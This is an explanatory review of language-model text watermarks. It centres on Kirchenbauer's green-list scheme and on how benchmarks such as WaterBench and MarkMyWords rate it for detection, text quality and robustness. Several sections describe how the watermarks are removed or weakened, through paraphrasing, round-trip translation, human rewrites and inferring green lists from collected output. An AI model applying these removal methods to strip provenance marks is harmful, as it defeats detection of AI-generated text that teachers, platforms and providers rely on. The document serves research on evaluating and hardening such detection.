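# How benchmarks of language-model watermarks rate John Kirchenbauer's green-list scheme

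## The green-list watermark and the schemes it is compared with

A text watermark is a pattern in writing that readers do not notice but a program can find. A company that runs a chatbot can mark everything the chatbot writes, and a teacher, a website or the company itself can later test whether a text came from that chatbot. *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) names two main requirements for a watermark. It should barely affect the quality of the text, and it should survive attempts to remove it.

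In January 2023, John Kirchenbauer, Jonas Geiping and four colleagues at the University of Maryland published *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. It describes a watermark that makes a model favour a changing, pseudorandom "green" part of its vocabulary. Later benchmarks use this green-list scheme as the reference for other watermarks, and it also appears in them as KGW, the soft watermark, the distribution-shift scheme or Soft Red List.

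### How a language model picks a word

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, choosing from a vocabulary that typically holds 50,000 or more. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the gap between their scores, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as likely.

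The program then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Before the draw, it divides all the logits by a number called the temperature. A low temperature widens the gaps between the logits and so favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most likely token.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is high after "My favourite food is", which could continue in many ways, and low after "Barack", where nearly all the probability is on "Obama". A watermark can only be embedded where the model could have chosen a different token, so low-entropy text can carry little of it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of the sentence about the quick brown fox, which a person and a machine would finish the same way.

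### Marking the text and finding the mark

The green-list scheme adds a few operations to each step of generation:

1. The program computes a hash of the previous token, that is, a number that looks random but always comes out the same for the same input. In private mode a secret key also goes into the hash.
2. That number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green fraction, γ, is the share of the vocabulary on the green list.
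3. The program adds a fixed bias, δ, to the logit of every green token and leaves the red ones alone.
4. It applies softmax and draws a token as usual.

The lists change from one position to the next, but anyone who has the hash function (and the key, if there is one) can rebuild them later from the text alone. Detection needs neither the model nor the prompt. The detector goes through the text, rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. In T tokens, a writer who knows nothing of the lists will hit green about γT times. The z-score measures how many standard deviations the actual count lies above that:

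z = (green − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

At γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 100 tokens would have 50 green ones on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. A text with 70 green tokens therefore has z = (70 − 50)/5 = 4, which is the usual threshold that Kirchenbauer and his co-authors use. Unmarked text exceeds 4 about 3 times in 100,000 if the statistical assumptions hold. For the same share of green tokens, z rises with length. A text that is 60% green scores 2 at 100 tokens and 4 at 400.

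At temperature 1, the bias multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by e^δ, which is about 7 at δ = 2 and about 22,000 at δ = 10. If the green and red lists each hold half the probability, δ = 2 raises the green share from 50% to 88%. If "Obama" is red with a probability of 99% and every alternative is green, "Obama" still comes up 93% of the time at δ = 2, so the sentence usually keeps the expected word but adds little to the watermark signal. At δ = 10, "Obama" comes up less than 1% of the time.

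Kirchenbauer and colleagues made this dependence on entropy exact. They define a "spike entropy", S = Σ p/(1 + mp), where the sum runs over the token probabilities p and m is a constant that depends on γ and δ. With α = e^δ, the expected number of green tokens is at least

γαTS / (1 + (α − 1)γ),

where S is now a lower bound on the text's average spike entropy. When one token has all the probability at every step, this comes to exactly γT, the count that unmarked text would give anyway. In the authors' test texts of 200 tokens, at γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, spike entropy averaged 0.807. The formula then guarantees 142 green tokens on average, and the real average was 159.5.

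### The hard, soft and "v2" versions

The scheme with a finite δ is the soft version. The January paper starts from a hard version, which splits the vocabulary in half and never allows a red token. The soft version approaches the hard one as δ grows without limit. Under the hard version, sixteen tokens are enough for z = 4, since all sixteen are green. But it also forbids "Obama" after "Barack" whenever "Obama" is red, and the paper presents it mainly as a proof of concept.

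In June 2023 the same group published a follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). It keeps the green lists, the bias and the z-test, and studies other ways to compute the hash. The original rule, which the follow-up calls LeftHash, hashes only the previous token. An observer who collects enough output can learn a token's green list by finding which words follow that token unusually often. Hashing several previous tokens makes this much harder, but with a simple hash, editing one word then changes the green lists at several later positions.

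The group's compromise, SelfHash, uses a context of four tokens and also feeds the candidate token into the hash. It takes its seed from whichever context token has the smallest hash value, so editing one of the others often does no damage. The follow-up also introduced WinMax, a detector for marked passages pasted into longer unmarked documents. It searches for the stretch of text with the highest z-score.

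*WaterBench* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) lists the follow-up as a separate competitor, the "V2 watermark". A ranking of V2 above the soft watermark therefore compares two hashing rules within one design.

### The rival schemes

Unigram is the scheme most similar to Kirchenbauer's. Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, use one fixed green list for every position. Changing a word then affects only that word's colour, whereas in the original scheme it also changes the green list for the next word. Zhao and colleagues prove that Unigram withstands twice as many edits as the original scheme. However, a fixed list is easier for an observer to guess.

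Scott Aaronson devised the exponential scheme while on leave at OpenAI, and the benchmarks credit it to him and Hendrik Kirchner. It changes how each token is drawn without changing the logits. *MarkMyWords* (Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) describes a keyed function that generates pseudorandom values from the last few tokens. The program combines these values with the model's probabilities to score the possible next tokens, then picks the one with the highest score. The detector checks whether the text correlates with the pseudorandom values. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson notes that the method needs a nonzero temperature because it works by replacing some of the randomness in the draw.

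*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that uses successive numbers from a long, fixed, secret random sequence to choose successive tokens, instead of hashing previous tokens. The detector looks for the best alignment between the text and the sequence, and its most robust form tolerates insertions and deletions. With two base models, it could still find the watermark in 35 tokens after random edits had corrupted 40–50% of them. With Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, it detected only about a quarter of the responses at p ≤ 0.01, because the answers had lower entropy. Detection also gets slower as the secret sequence gets longer.

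The exponential and Kuditipudi schemes aim to be "unbiased" or "distortion-free", meaning that, averaged over all possible keys, each token appears with exactly the probability the model assigns it. Suppose the model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%. An unbiased scheme can use the key to generate a secret number between 0 and 1 and write "cat" if the number is 0.6 or less. Each key always gives the same word, but across all keys that word is "cat" 60% of the time. The green-list scheme lacks this property. If exactly one of the two words, chosen at random, is green and δ = 2, "cat" has a 92% chance when it is green and a 17% chance when it is red, which averages to 54% rather than 60%.

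The exponential scheme is unbiased for a single draw with fresh randomness but can be biased over longer text. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) treats it as the standard distortion-free method. Kuditipudi and colleagues object that a hash of the last few tokens returns the same values whenever those tokens recur, so the same choices recur too. They found visible repetition with both the green-list and exponential schemes on prompts such as a request for a list of 20 movies.

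A stricter standard requires a watermark to be "indistinguishable" or "undetectable". *SoK* (2024) defines this to mean that nobody without the key can feasibly tell the marked model from the original, even after many queries of their own choosing. A scheme that meets this standard cannot lower quality by any measure that a computer can efficiently calculate, because that measure could be used to detect the watermark without the key. According to *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025), the green-list, Unigram, exponential and Kuditipudi schemes all fail to meet the standard.

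*An Ensemble Framework for Unbiased Language Model Watermarking* (2025) points out that unbiased schemes, which leave the average distribution unchanged, give the detector an inherently weak signal. The green-list scheme does not preserve the distribution exactly, but in return it lets the user adjust the strength of the signal.

### How the authors tested their own scheme

For the January paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues took news-like web pages from a public dataset called C4, cut off the end of each, and had OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, write a new ending of about 200 tokens. They made about 500 such texts for each setting. They measured the strength of the mark by z-score and the quality of the text by perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model, in this case the larger OPT-2.7B. Lower perplexity usually counts as more fluent. With ordinary random sampling,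 the detector caught these shares of the marked texts:

| Bias δ | Green fraction γ | Caught at z > 4 | Caught at z > 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 76.7% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 100% | 99.8% |

The detector flagged none of the human-written texts in these runs. Most of the marked texts it missed were low-entropy, such as passages the model had memorised or sports results full of dates and times. In another test, the language model T5 replaced words in the marked texts. Replacing up to 10% of the words barely reduced detection. Replacing up to 30% reduced it much more, but also tripled the perplexity.

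These are good detection results, but the evidence on quality is thinner. News-story continuations are easy to watermark, and perplexity is a poor measure of writing quality. Piet and colleagues rejected it for their benchmark because it favours repetitive text. In two of the January paper's own samples, the watermarked version has the lower perplexity (1.93 against 3.15 and 4.10 against 9.24), but that doesn't show that the watermark improved the prose.

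The June follow-up moved to the larger LLaMA-7B, with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2 as defaults, and concentrated on edited text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and the paraphrasing model Dipper rewrite marked passages. The AUC, which is the chance that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one, stayed above 0.85 with 200 tokens and above 0.9 with 600. They also paid 14 graduate students to rewrite passages to remove the mark, with prizes for the best. The students weakened the mark more than the models did, but the detector still found it after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

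To assess quality, the follow-up added measures of word variety and similarity in meaning, human ratings, and a trivia quiz. Llama-2-7B-chat answered 52.3% of the 1,000 quiz questions correctly without a watermark, 51.7% with LeftHash and 52.4% with SelfHash. These scores are only limited evidence that the watermark does no harm, because the answers were short and predictable and the watermark was barely present in them, with an average z-score below 1. The signal was also weak in code, because its syntax leaves few free choices.

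### Why it became the reference, and the trouble with tuning

The scheme was easy to adopt because Kirchenbauer and colleagues published their code, the method works on existing models without retraining, and the detector needs only a hash function and a count. It was also easy to modify. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MarkLLM*, name one of the field's two main families after it and list variants that try to improve text quality, robustness, the amount of information in the mark, or performance on low-entropy text. Piet and colleagues count nine later works that build on its way of choosing tokens, and the original scheme is an obvious baseline for new variants.

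A rival can beat the green-list scheme too easily, because the result depends on the settings. Raising δ makes the watermark easier to detect but the text worse. At δ = 10, almost any rival will produce better text than the green-list scheme. At δ = 1, the green-list scheme will miss about a quarter of the texts in the table above, so a rival can look like the better detector. Researchers can't simply give every scheme the same settings, because the exponential scheme has no δ. Tu and colleagues found that the worst text quality among schemes tuned to catch 70% of marked texts would have ranked first among schemes tuned to catch 95%.

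Studies disagree on good settings for the green-list scheme. In the January tests, a green fraction of 0.1 gave the best trade-off between z-score and perplexity. Piet and colleagues fix the fraction at 0.5 and report that other values made all their measures worse. They used different models and a different measure of quality, which may explain the disagreement. The right δ also varies by model. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had to double it to 4 for the study with human writers because the chatbot Vicuna produced text with less entropy than the base model.

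The benchmarks differ in how they choose each scheme's settings. WaterBench tunes every scheme to the same detection rate and then compares quality. MarkMyWords searches hundreds of settings for ones that preserve quality and then measures how much text the detector needs. MarkLLM runs each scheme at a single configuration, which Piet and colleagues consider unfair to schemes that might do better at another. They also object that WaterBench requires detection in answers of fewer than ten tokens, which in their experience is possible only with a serious loss of quality.

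## Equal detection rates, measured quality: WaterBench and EntroBench

Before comparing quality in WaterBench, Tu and colleagues tune every watermark to about the same "watermarking strength", the share of marked texts that the detector flags. They start from a scheme's default settings and try combinations of green fraction and bias until this share is close to 95%, or 70% in a second round. They then slightly adjust the z-score threshold, normally 4, to bring the share closer to the target. Finally, they fix the settings and measure detection and quality together.

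WaterBench tested the hard and soft versions of the green-list scheme, the V2 watermark from the June follow-up, and Unigram, which the paper calls the GPT watermark. The first three come from Kirchenbauer's group and Unigram is closely related to them, so WaterBench mostly ranks variants of one approach. The main models are two that follow instructions, Meta's Llama2-7B-chat and the Chinese model InternLM-7B.

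### Nine tasks in five categories

The length of a text limits how much of a watermark it can hold, so Tu and colleagues sorted their tasks by the length of the input and of the answer:

| Category | Tasks | Average reference answer, in tokens | Quality measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short input, short answer | Facts about entities (KoLA); concept questions (Copen) | 3; 2 | F1 |
| Short input, long answer | Simple explanations (ELI5); finance questions (FiQA) | 237; 251 | ROUGE-L |
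| Long input, short answer | Questions across several documents (HotpotQA); code completion (LCC) | 3; 9 | F1; edit similarity |
| Long input, long answer | News summaries (MultiNews); meeting summaries (QMSum) | 261; 77 | ROUGE-L |
| Open-ended | Following instructions (AlpacaFarm) | 64 | GPT-4 judge |

AlpacaFarm has 805 examples and each of the other tasks has 200. F1 and ROUGE-L measure overlap with a reference answer. F1 counts shared words and penalises extra ones, while ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Edit similarity is higher when the output needs fewer changes to match the correct code.

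For AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 picks the better of two answers, one from the tested model and one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. To check GPT-4's judgment, three people made the same choice for 100 answers from the unmarked model and 100 from each of its four marked versions, which were marked at strength 0.7. They preferred the unmarked Llama2 to text-davinci-003 50.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 54.7% of the time. Agreement between GPT-4 and each person, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was above 0.6 and reached 0.83 with one of them. The three people agreed with each other at around 0.6, so GPT-4 was about as good a judge as another person.

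### The scores

For Llama2-7B-chat, Tu and colleagues report these scores, where "overall" is the average of the nine tasks:

| Watermark | Overall, strength 0.95 | Instructions, 0.95 | Overall, strength 0.7 | ELI5 and FiQA, 0.7 | Instructions, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3 | 54.7 | 28.3 | 21.3 | 54.7 |
| V2 | 11.2 | 0.9 | 19.5 | 19.4 | 17.0 |
| Soft | 10.7 | 0.6 | 18.6 | 19.4 | 19.0 |
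| Hard | 10.1 | 1.1 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 17.3 |
| Unigram | 9.1 | 0.2 | 14.5 | 13.8 | 4.1 |

At strength 0.95, every scheme lowers the model's overall score by at least 60%, and the marked models almost never beat text-davinci-003. At 0.7, the three Kirchenbauer versions lower scores on the long answers to ELI5 and FiQA by only about 9%, and the detector still catches at least 99.5% of the texts. But on instructions, they reduce the model's wins by about two thirds.

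ROUGE-L probably understates the damage to long answers. At 0.95, the soft version still keeps nearly half of its ROUGE-L score on them, but some of the text is gibberish. When asked to explain American street names to a five-year-old, the marked model soon produces phrases like "kotta insteada kettas yaknowa".

Detectors with equal true positive rates can also have different false positive rates. At strength 0.95 on Llama2, the Unigram detector wrongly flagged about 3% of the human-written reference answers, and 7.5% of the long ones on ELI5 and FiQA. The other three detectors flagged 0.5% or less overall. Unigram still came last, even though its test was more lenient than theirs.

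### What the settings did to the text

The settings explain most of the collapse. For the soft version at 0.95, Tu and colleagues used γ = 0.1 and δ = 10, whereas Kirchenbauer's group used γ = 0.25 and δ = 2 in their follow-up. A bias of 10 almost bans red tokens, and with γ = 0.1, nine tenths of the vocabulary is red at each step. The model can therefore use its preferred word only when that word is green or when the model is almost certain of it.

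In one sample in the appendix, a model with the soft version of the watermark answers a question about gold mining with one clumsy sentence, then repeats "In recent history" until it reaches the length limit. Tu and colleagues suggest the hash causes such loops, a weakness Kuditipudi and colleagues had also pointed out. The bias may also make the model less likely to choose the token that ends the text.

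For the 0.7 round on Llama2, the search mostly weakened the watermark by enlarging the green list. It left the bias very high, and even raised it for the soft version and Unigram:

| Watermark | γ and δ at 0.95 | Shortest text that can pass z = 4 | γ and δ at 0.7 | Shortest text that can pass z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | 0.25, 15 | 6 tokens | 0.75, 15 | 49 tokens |
| Soft | 0.1, 10 | 2 tokens | 0.75, 15 | 49 tokens |
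| Hard | 0.25, no red tokens | 6 tokens | 0.75, no red tokens | 49 tokens |
| Unigram | 0.1, 10 | 2 tokens | 0.65, 12.5 | 30 tokens |

WaterBench tests no bias below 10, so the soft version behaved almost like the hard one. At strength 0.7, their overall scores differ by only 0.2. The results show that near-total bans on red words badly damage text quality, but they provide little evidence about the mild bias that Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended.

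Experiments with more ordinary settings mostly found much smaller losses than the 60% in WaterBench. In *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks*, Ajith, Singh and Pruthi (2023) tested three watermarks of the Kirchenbauer type on three language models, using settings they considered realistic. Performance fell by about 7% on multiple-choice questions, 10–15% on short written answers and 5–15% on long ones. Classification tasks lost 10–20% on average, but in the worst case they lost everything. These losses still matter, and perplexity did not predict them.

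### Why short answers set the terms

The "shortest text" columns above come from a calculation that Tu and colleagues do not give, but it follows directly from the z-score. The strongest possible watermark makes every token green. A text of T green tokens has

z = (T − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)) = √(T(1 − γ)/γ),

so it passes z = 4 only if it has more than 16γ/(1 − γ) tokens. At γ = 0.1 the limit is 1.8, so two tokens are enough. At γ = 0.75 it is 48, so the text needs 49. No bias, however large, can get around this limit. The slightly adjusted thresholds in WaterBench, from 3.8 to 4.2, move the figure of 49 to between 44 and 53.

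This explains an odd result at strength 0.7. On the factual questions with short answers, Tu and colleagues detected none of the texts from the three Kirchenbauer versions. Answers of a few words could not have passed the test even if every token had been green. They detected 11.8% of the texts from Unigram, which needed only 30 tokens.

The same arithmetic explains why the search for 95% ended at such extreme settings. The four tasks with short answers supply 800 of the 2,405 texts. A detector that caught every longer text and no short ones would reach 67%, close to the 70% target. To reach 95%, it must also catch about 85% of the short answers. That requires a very small green list, which must then be used for the long answers too.

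Piet and colleagues consider this target unreasonable because of how much it reduces quality. On their own short summaries and question-answering tasks, they accept that the answers are too short for the watermark to be detected.

The objection to WaterBench's 0.95 target is right, because a company has little reason to ruin its long answers to identify a two-word one. The headline scores therefore describe a watermark that nobody would deploy. Including short answers is still useful, because people often ask chatbots for a name, a yes or no, or a line of code, and a benchmark made up only of essays would hide how badly watermarks work on such requests. The 0.7 results also show what happens when most short answers may go undetected.

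Relying on a single pair of settings is a separate weakness. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller comparison would trace the whole trade-off between detection and quality, but say they lacked the computing resources. Their appendix shows that the choice of settings affects the results. For the soft version, a second setting with γ = 0.25 and δ = 15 beat the one in the main results on both detection (96.7% against 94.9%) and quality (11.0 against 10.7). They chose the lower-scoring setting because its detection rate was closer to 95%.

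### How stable the ranking is

V2 comes first on Llama2-7B at both strengths, but its lead means less than it seems to because V2 differs from the soft version mainly in its detector, WinMax. The follow-up paper proposed new hashing rules, but Tu and colleagues ran V2 with LeftHash, the same rule as the soft version. At the same γ and δ, the two should therefore produce text of equal quality. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 15 they nearly do, with overall scores of 11.2 for V2 and 11.0 for the soft version.

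On the short factual questions, however, V2 scores 11.2 at these settings and the soft version 4.7. The gap may be due to chance. Under LeftHash, the green list for the first token of an answer depends only on the last token of the prompt. In a chat format, every prompt ends with the same marker, so a single random draw can decide whether any answer in the run may begin with "True". In one sample that fits this explanation, the unmarked model answers a true-or-false question with "True", while the soft version writes "Sure thing! here is answer according to information at True". F1 would penalise the extra words even if the answer were correct.

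The order also changes from model to model. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *WaterSearch*, repeated the test at about 95% detection on Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model from Alibaba, with a second code-completion task added. The overall scores should therefore be compared within each row:

| Model | None | V2 | Soft | Hard | Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.3 | 11.2 | 10.7 | 10.1 | 9.1 |
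| InternLM-7B | 23.3 | 8.9 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Llama2-13B | 26.7 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | not given | 14.0 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 12.6 |

Each of the three Kirchenbauer versions comes first on at least one model. Unigram comes last on all four, though only narrowly on InternLM. This makes sense at such extreme settings, because Unigram's fixed list forbids a word throughout the text, whereas a changing list may allow it in the next place.

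The soft version's clear lead on Qwen2.5 comes from two tasks with short answers. It scores 41.0 on the concept questions, against 4.5 for the hard version, and 36.1 against 13.6 on HotpotQA. Without those two tasks, the hard version would be ahead. Part of the reason may be that the soft version's finite bias lets a model keep an answer it is almost certain of. Luck with the green lists probably matters too. Lin and colleagues tested a method that writes each passage with several sets of green lists, then picks a version that balances similarity to the unmarked text against the strength of the mark. With four sets, the hard version's score on the concept questions rose from 4.5 to 37.8.

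It is unclear whether newer and larger models lose less quality to the watermark. Ajith and colleagues found some evidence that the losses shrink as models get stronger. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the soft version scored 23.6 on Qwen3-14B but only 16.7 on the larger Qwen3-32B. The larger model also had a shorter input limit and a higher detection rate (97.4% against 93.1%), so the difference in scores can't be attributed to size alone.

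### A scheme from outside the family

An appendix to WaterBench also tests two versions of an unbiased watermark by Zhengmian Hu and colleagues. On Llama2-7B they scored 27.9 and 29.1 overall, close to the unmarked model's 28.3, but the detector identified only 54% and 65% of the watermarked texts. Tu and colleagues read this as the usual trade-off between watermark strength and text quality.

The results by task are more favourable to Hu's scheme. On ELI5 and FiQA, the detector caught 99.2% and 100% of the long answers, with almost no change in ROUGE-L. The Kirchenbauer versions lost 9% at strength 0.7, with similar detection. Hu's scheme failed mainly on short answers, where the green-list versions at that strength also did badly.

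This comparison is rougher than the main one, because Tu and colleagues did not tune Hu's scheme to a common strength and used a different statistical test for it. The marked models also won about 63% of the instruction comparisons, against 54.7% for the unmarked model. An unbiased watermark should not improve a model, so something else may have differed between the runs. Still, this is WaterBench's only test of a scheme outside the green-list family, and the green-list versions score worse on quality.

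### EntroBench: varying the entropy

WaterBench groups tasks by length, but even a long text can be hard to watermark if its entropy is low, as it often is in code. In *EntroBench*, Qin, Tu and colleagues (2026) group tasks by entropy instead. They tested eight watermarking methods on seven tasks at three entropy levels, and chose each method's settings by a search based on one anchor dataset.

No method performed consistently across the three levels. The trade-off between detection and quality also changed with the task and its entropy, so a ranking from one kind of text may not hold for another.

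Qin and colleagues also tested how ordinary use of marked text affects the watermark, which WaterBench does not cover. They found that common user behaviour could weaken the watermark substantially, even when nobody was trying to remove it.

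## Equal quality, measured text length: MarkMyWords

In MarkMyWords, Piet and colleagues reverse WaterBench's procedure. They keep only the settings that barely lower text quality, then measure how many tokens the detector needs. This is closer to the choice a company faces, since few would accept noticeably worse answers in exchange for a watermark.

### The tasks and the search

The main benchmark has 296 prompts: 100 for a report on a well-known book, 96 for a short story and 100 for a fake news article about a politician's visit. Piet and colleagues chose them because people could misuse a model in these ways, and because long answers (up to 1,024 tokens) leave room for a watermark. The texts were generated with Llama 2 7B-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

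The benchmark compares four ways of drawing a token: the green-list, exponential, inverse transform and binary rules. The inverse transform rule, from Kuditipudi and colleagues, puts the vocabulary in a secret order, adds up the tokens' probabilities in that order, and takes the token at which the running total reaches a secret number between 0 and 1. The binary rule, from Miranda Christ and colleagues, turns tokens into strings of bits and uses secret numbers to choose each bit.

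Piet and colleagues treat the source of the secret numbers as a separate part of a watermark. It can be a hash of recent tokens or a fixed, repeating sequence. They tried more than 1,200 combinations of parts and settings, which took about a week on four graphics processors. "Exponential" in their ranking therefore means the best combination that uses the exponential draw, and that combination may differ from Aaronson and Kirchner's version.

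This approach also gives some evidence on Unigram, which is effectively the green-list rule with a fixed sequence of length one. Piet and colleagues recommend a sequence of four because shorter ones harmed quality. Overall, detection took 20 to 200 more tokens with fixed sequences than with hashes of the text.

Llama 3 8B grades the quality of each text out of 100, based on accuracy, detail and correct language. Unwatermarked text from Llama 2 averages about 90, with a margin of error of half a point. The main ranking includes only watermark settings that lose at most 1% of that score. Watermark size is the median length of the shortest opening stretch that the detector flags at a false positive rate of 2%.

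### The tamper-resistance score

Settings must also pass a tamper-resistance test. Piet and colleagues shuffle, delete and duplicate words, swap in synonyms, add typos, lowercase the text, contract or expand verbs, and translate the text into French or Russian and back. For each attack, they record what share of the quality remains and what share of the texts the detector still flags.

MarkMyWords plots detection against retained quality. Untouched text sits at (1, 1) and an empty page at (0, 0). A perfect attack would sit at (1, 0), with full quality and no detection. The lowest curve through the plotted points shows the best an attacker can do, including by using different attacks on different texts. The score R is twice the area under that curve. If attackers can do no better than replace some texts with empty pages, the curve is the diagonal, the area is one half and R is 1. If they can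 remove the watermark without reducing quality, R is 0.

Piet and colleagues exclude paraphrasing by a language model from R, reasoning that a good paraphrasing model may be expensive or may watermark its own output. This makes R a generous measure, because paraphrasing was among their most effective attacks. Dropping the required minimum, R > 0.2, changed none of the green-list scheme's results.

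### The ranking

These are the median numbers of tokens needed for detection, with at most 1% quality loss and R above 0.2. A dash means that no acceptable setting gave a finite median:

| Model | Temperature | Green-list | Exponential | Inverse transform | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0 | 53 | – | – | – |
| Llama 2 | 0.3 | 55 | – | – | – |
| Llama 2 | 0.7 | 50 | 178.5 | 453.5 | – |
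| Llama 2 | 1 | 114.5 | 100 | 205 | 372.5 |
| Mistral | 0 | 48 | – | – | – |
| Mistral | 0.3 | 43 | 456.5 | – | – |
| Mistral | 0.7 | 43 | 108 | 206 | 454.5 |
| Mistral | 1 | 73 | 68 | 116 | 174 |

The green-list scheme ranks first at every temperature up to 0.7, usually by a wide margin. At temperature 1, the exponential scheme is slightly ahead on both models, although Piet and colleagues describe the green-list scheme as the winner on Mistral at every temperature. When they allow a 10% loss of quality, the green-list scheme also wins at temperature 1, with 73 tokens against 80.5 on Llama 2 and 38 against 58 on Mistral.

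Piet and colleagues suggest two reasons for the green-list scheme's success. It can change the model's distribution, which gives it more ways to embed a signal. It also adds its bias before the program applies the temperature, so it still works when the temperature is low. The other three rules act after that step, and at temperature zero they have no randomness to replace.

The selection rule helps the green-list scheme too. Its bias, δ, can be raised until the quality loss reaches the limit, while an unbiased scheme has no such setting and may lose much less quality than the limit allows. The winning settings on Llama 2 used δ = 5 at temperatures up to 0.7 and δ = 2.5 at temperature 1. At temperature zero with δ = 5, a red token is chosen only if the model gives it at least e⁵, or about 148, times the probability of the best green one.

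Detecting the watermark took about as many tokens in legal research, summaries of technical standards and book reports in French as in the main tasks. It took two to three times as many in paraphrases and translations, where the given text leaves the model less freedom.

### Does a watermark for prose need to be indistinguishable?

Piet and colleagues argue that prose does not need an indistinguishable watermark's guarantee of unharmed quality. The green-list scheme lacks that guarantee, yet with suitable settings it lost almost no quality and needed the fewest tokens at most temperatures. Recognising the watermark might help an attacker remove it, but attackers can simply paraphrase the text, which also works against indistinguishable schemes.

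The second point is convincing, but the first depends on how well an 8-billion-parameter judge detects damage. Giboulot and Furon (2024), in *WaterMax*, tried ratings by language models and several other measures, and concluded that only perplexity and ROUGE-L consistently changed with the strength of the watermark. Piet and colleagues had ruled out perplexity, but their judge did give lower scores as the bias rose, so it detected some of the damage. The ranking also stayed the same under MAUVE, a measure of how far the marked texts as a group differ from the unmarked ones. Still, "no perceivable loss" in *MarkMyWords* means no loss that these two automatic measures could detect, because the study did not ask human readers.

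### Code and multiple-choice questions

Piet and colleagues limit their argument to prose because the same settings did badly on tasks where one wrong token matters. They had Llama 3 8B solve 300 introductory programming problems at temperature 1, using the settings that had worked best for Llama 2:

| Watermark | Tests passed | Programs detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | – |
| Green-list | 11% | 40% |
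| Exponential | 11.5% | 58% |

Both schemes reduced the model's passes by about a third, but the exponential scheme marked more of the programs. Its loss seems odd because the method is meant to preserve the model's distribution. The cause is probably the repetition that Kuditipudi and colleagues had found in hashed schemes, since code often reuses the same short sequences of tokens. A fixed sequence of 16 secret numbers avoided the loss but marked only 28% of the programs at temperature 1, and none of the versions that preserved code quality worked at lower temperatures.

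On 2,000 multiple-choice questions, the green-list scheme led Llama 2 to make 5–10% more mistakes and Mistral 2–7% more. Other schemes showed no loss of accuracy. When the model is unsure between B and C, a bonus for whichever letter is green can decide the answer. The watermark brings no benefit in this case, because nobody can detect it in so short an answer. A company could reduce this problem by switching the watermark off for code and one-letter answers, if it can recognise such requests.

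### Paraphrase and translation

The paper is inconsistent about how often a single request to GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the text removes the watermark. The introduction gives a rate of 50% for the best scheme, while the results section gives 60% or more for the two best schemes. Translating the text into Russian and back was less effective, and succeeded less than 20% of the time at all but one temperature.

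Piet and colleagues note that they chose these settings to make the watermark detectable in short texts rather than robust. A later benchmark, WaterPark, reached conflicting results on robustness.

The translation result also depends on the lenient 2% threshold. Giboulot and Furon ran the same suite of attacks at a false positive rate of one in a million, on texts of at most 256 tokens. Under those conditions, none of the schemes they tested, including the green-list scheme, survived translation.

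### The 2% false positive rate

At a false positive rate of 2%, a teacher who checks 150 honest essays will wrongly suspect three students on average. Kirchenbauer and colleagues usually set the threshold at z = 4, which gives a false positive rate more than 600 times lower. Piet and colleagues do not say how long their texts would have to be to reach that threshold, but the z-score allows a rough estimate.

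A 2% false positive rate corresponds to z = 2.05, about half of 4. For a constant share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the length, so doubling it takes about four times as many tokens:

(4 / 2.05)² ≈ 3.8

On this estimate, the 50 to 55 tokens on Llama 2 become roughly 190 to 210, and the 114.5 tokens at temperature 1 become about 430. The watermark would still work on a one-page essay but no longer on a short paragraph.

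The results in *WaterMax* are consistent with this. Lowering the false positive rate from 2% to one in a million raises the required z-score to 4.75, which takes about 5.4 times as many tokens, or about 610 at temperature 1. Giboulot and Furon found that at the one-in-a-million rate on Llama 2, the detector caught very few green-list texts when the limit was 256 tokens, but nearly all of them when it was 1,024.

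Using the shortest flagged opening also understates how many tokens detection needs. The 2% rate applies to a single test at a length chosen in advance. Testing a text after every token gives the score many opportunities to cross the threshold by chance, and the search stops the first time it does, even though the score might fall below the threshold again a few tokens later. Because the size is a median, half of the texts need more tokens than the reported figure.

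All four schemes benefit from the same leniency, so a stricter test could well produce the same ranking. It would not support the claim that the watermark is ready for use on prose at 50 to 60 tokens. A company that acts on individual texts should expect to need a few hundred tokens.

### Comparisons by the authors of newer schemes

Researchers who propose a new watermark often plot detectability against text quality, with the green-list scheme as the baseline. This is a better test than comparing the schemes at a single setting, but the researchers choose the baseline's settings themselves and benefit if their own method wins.

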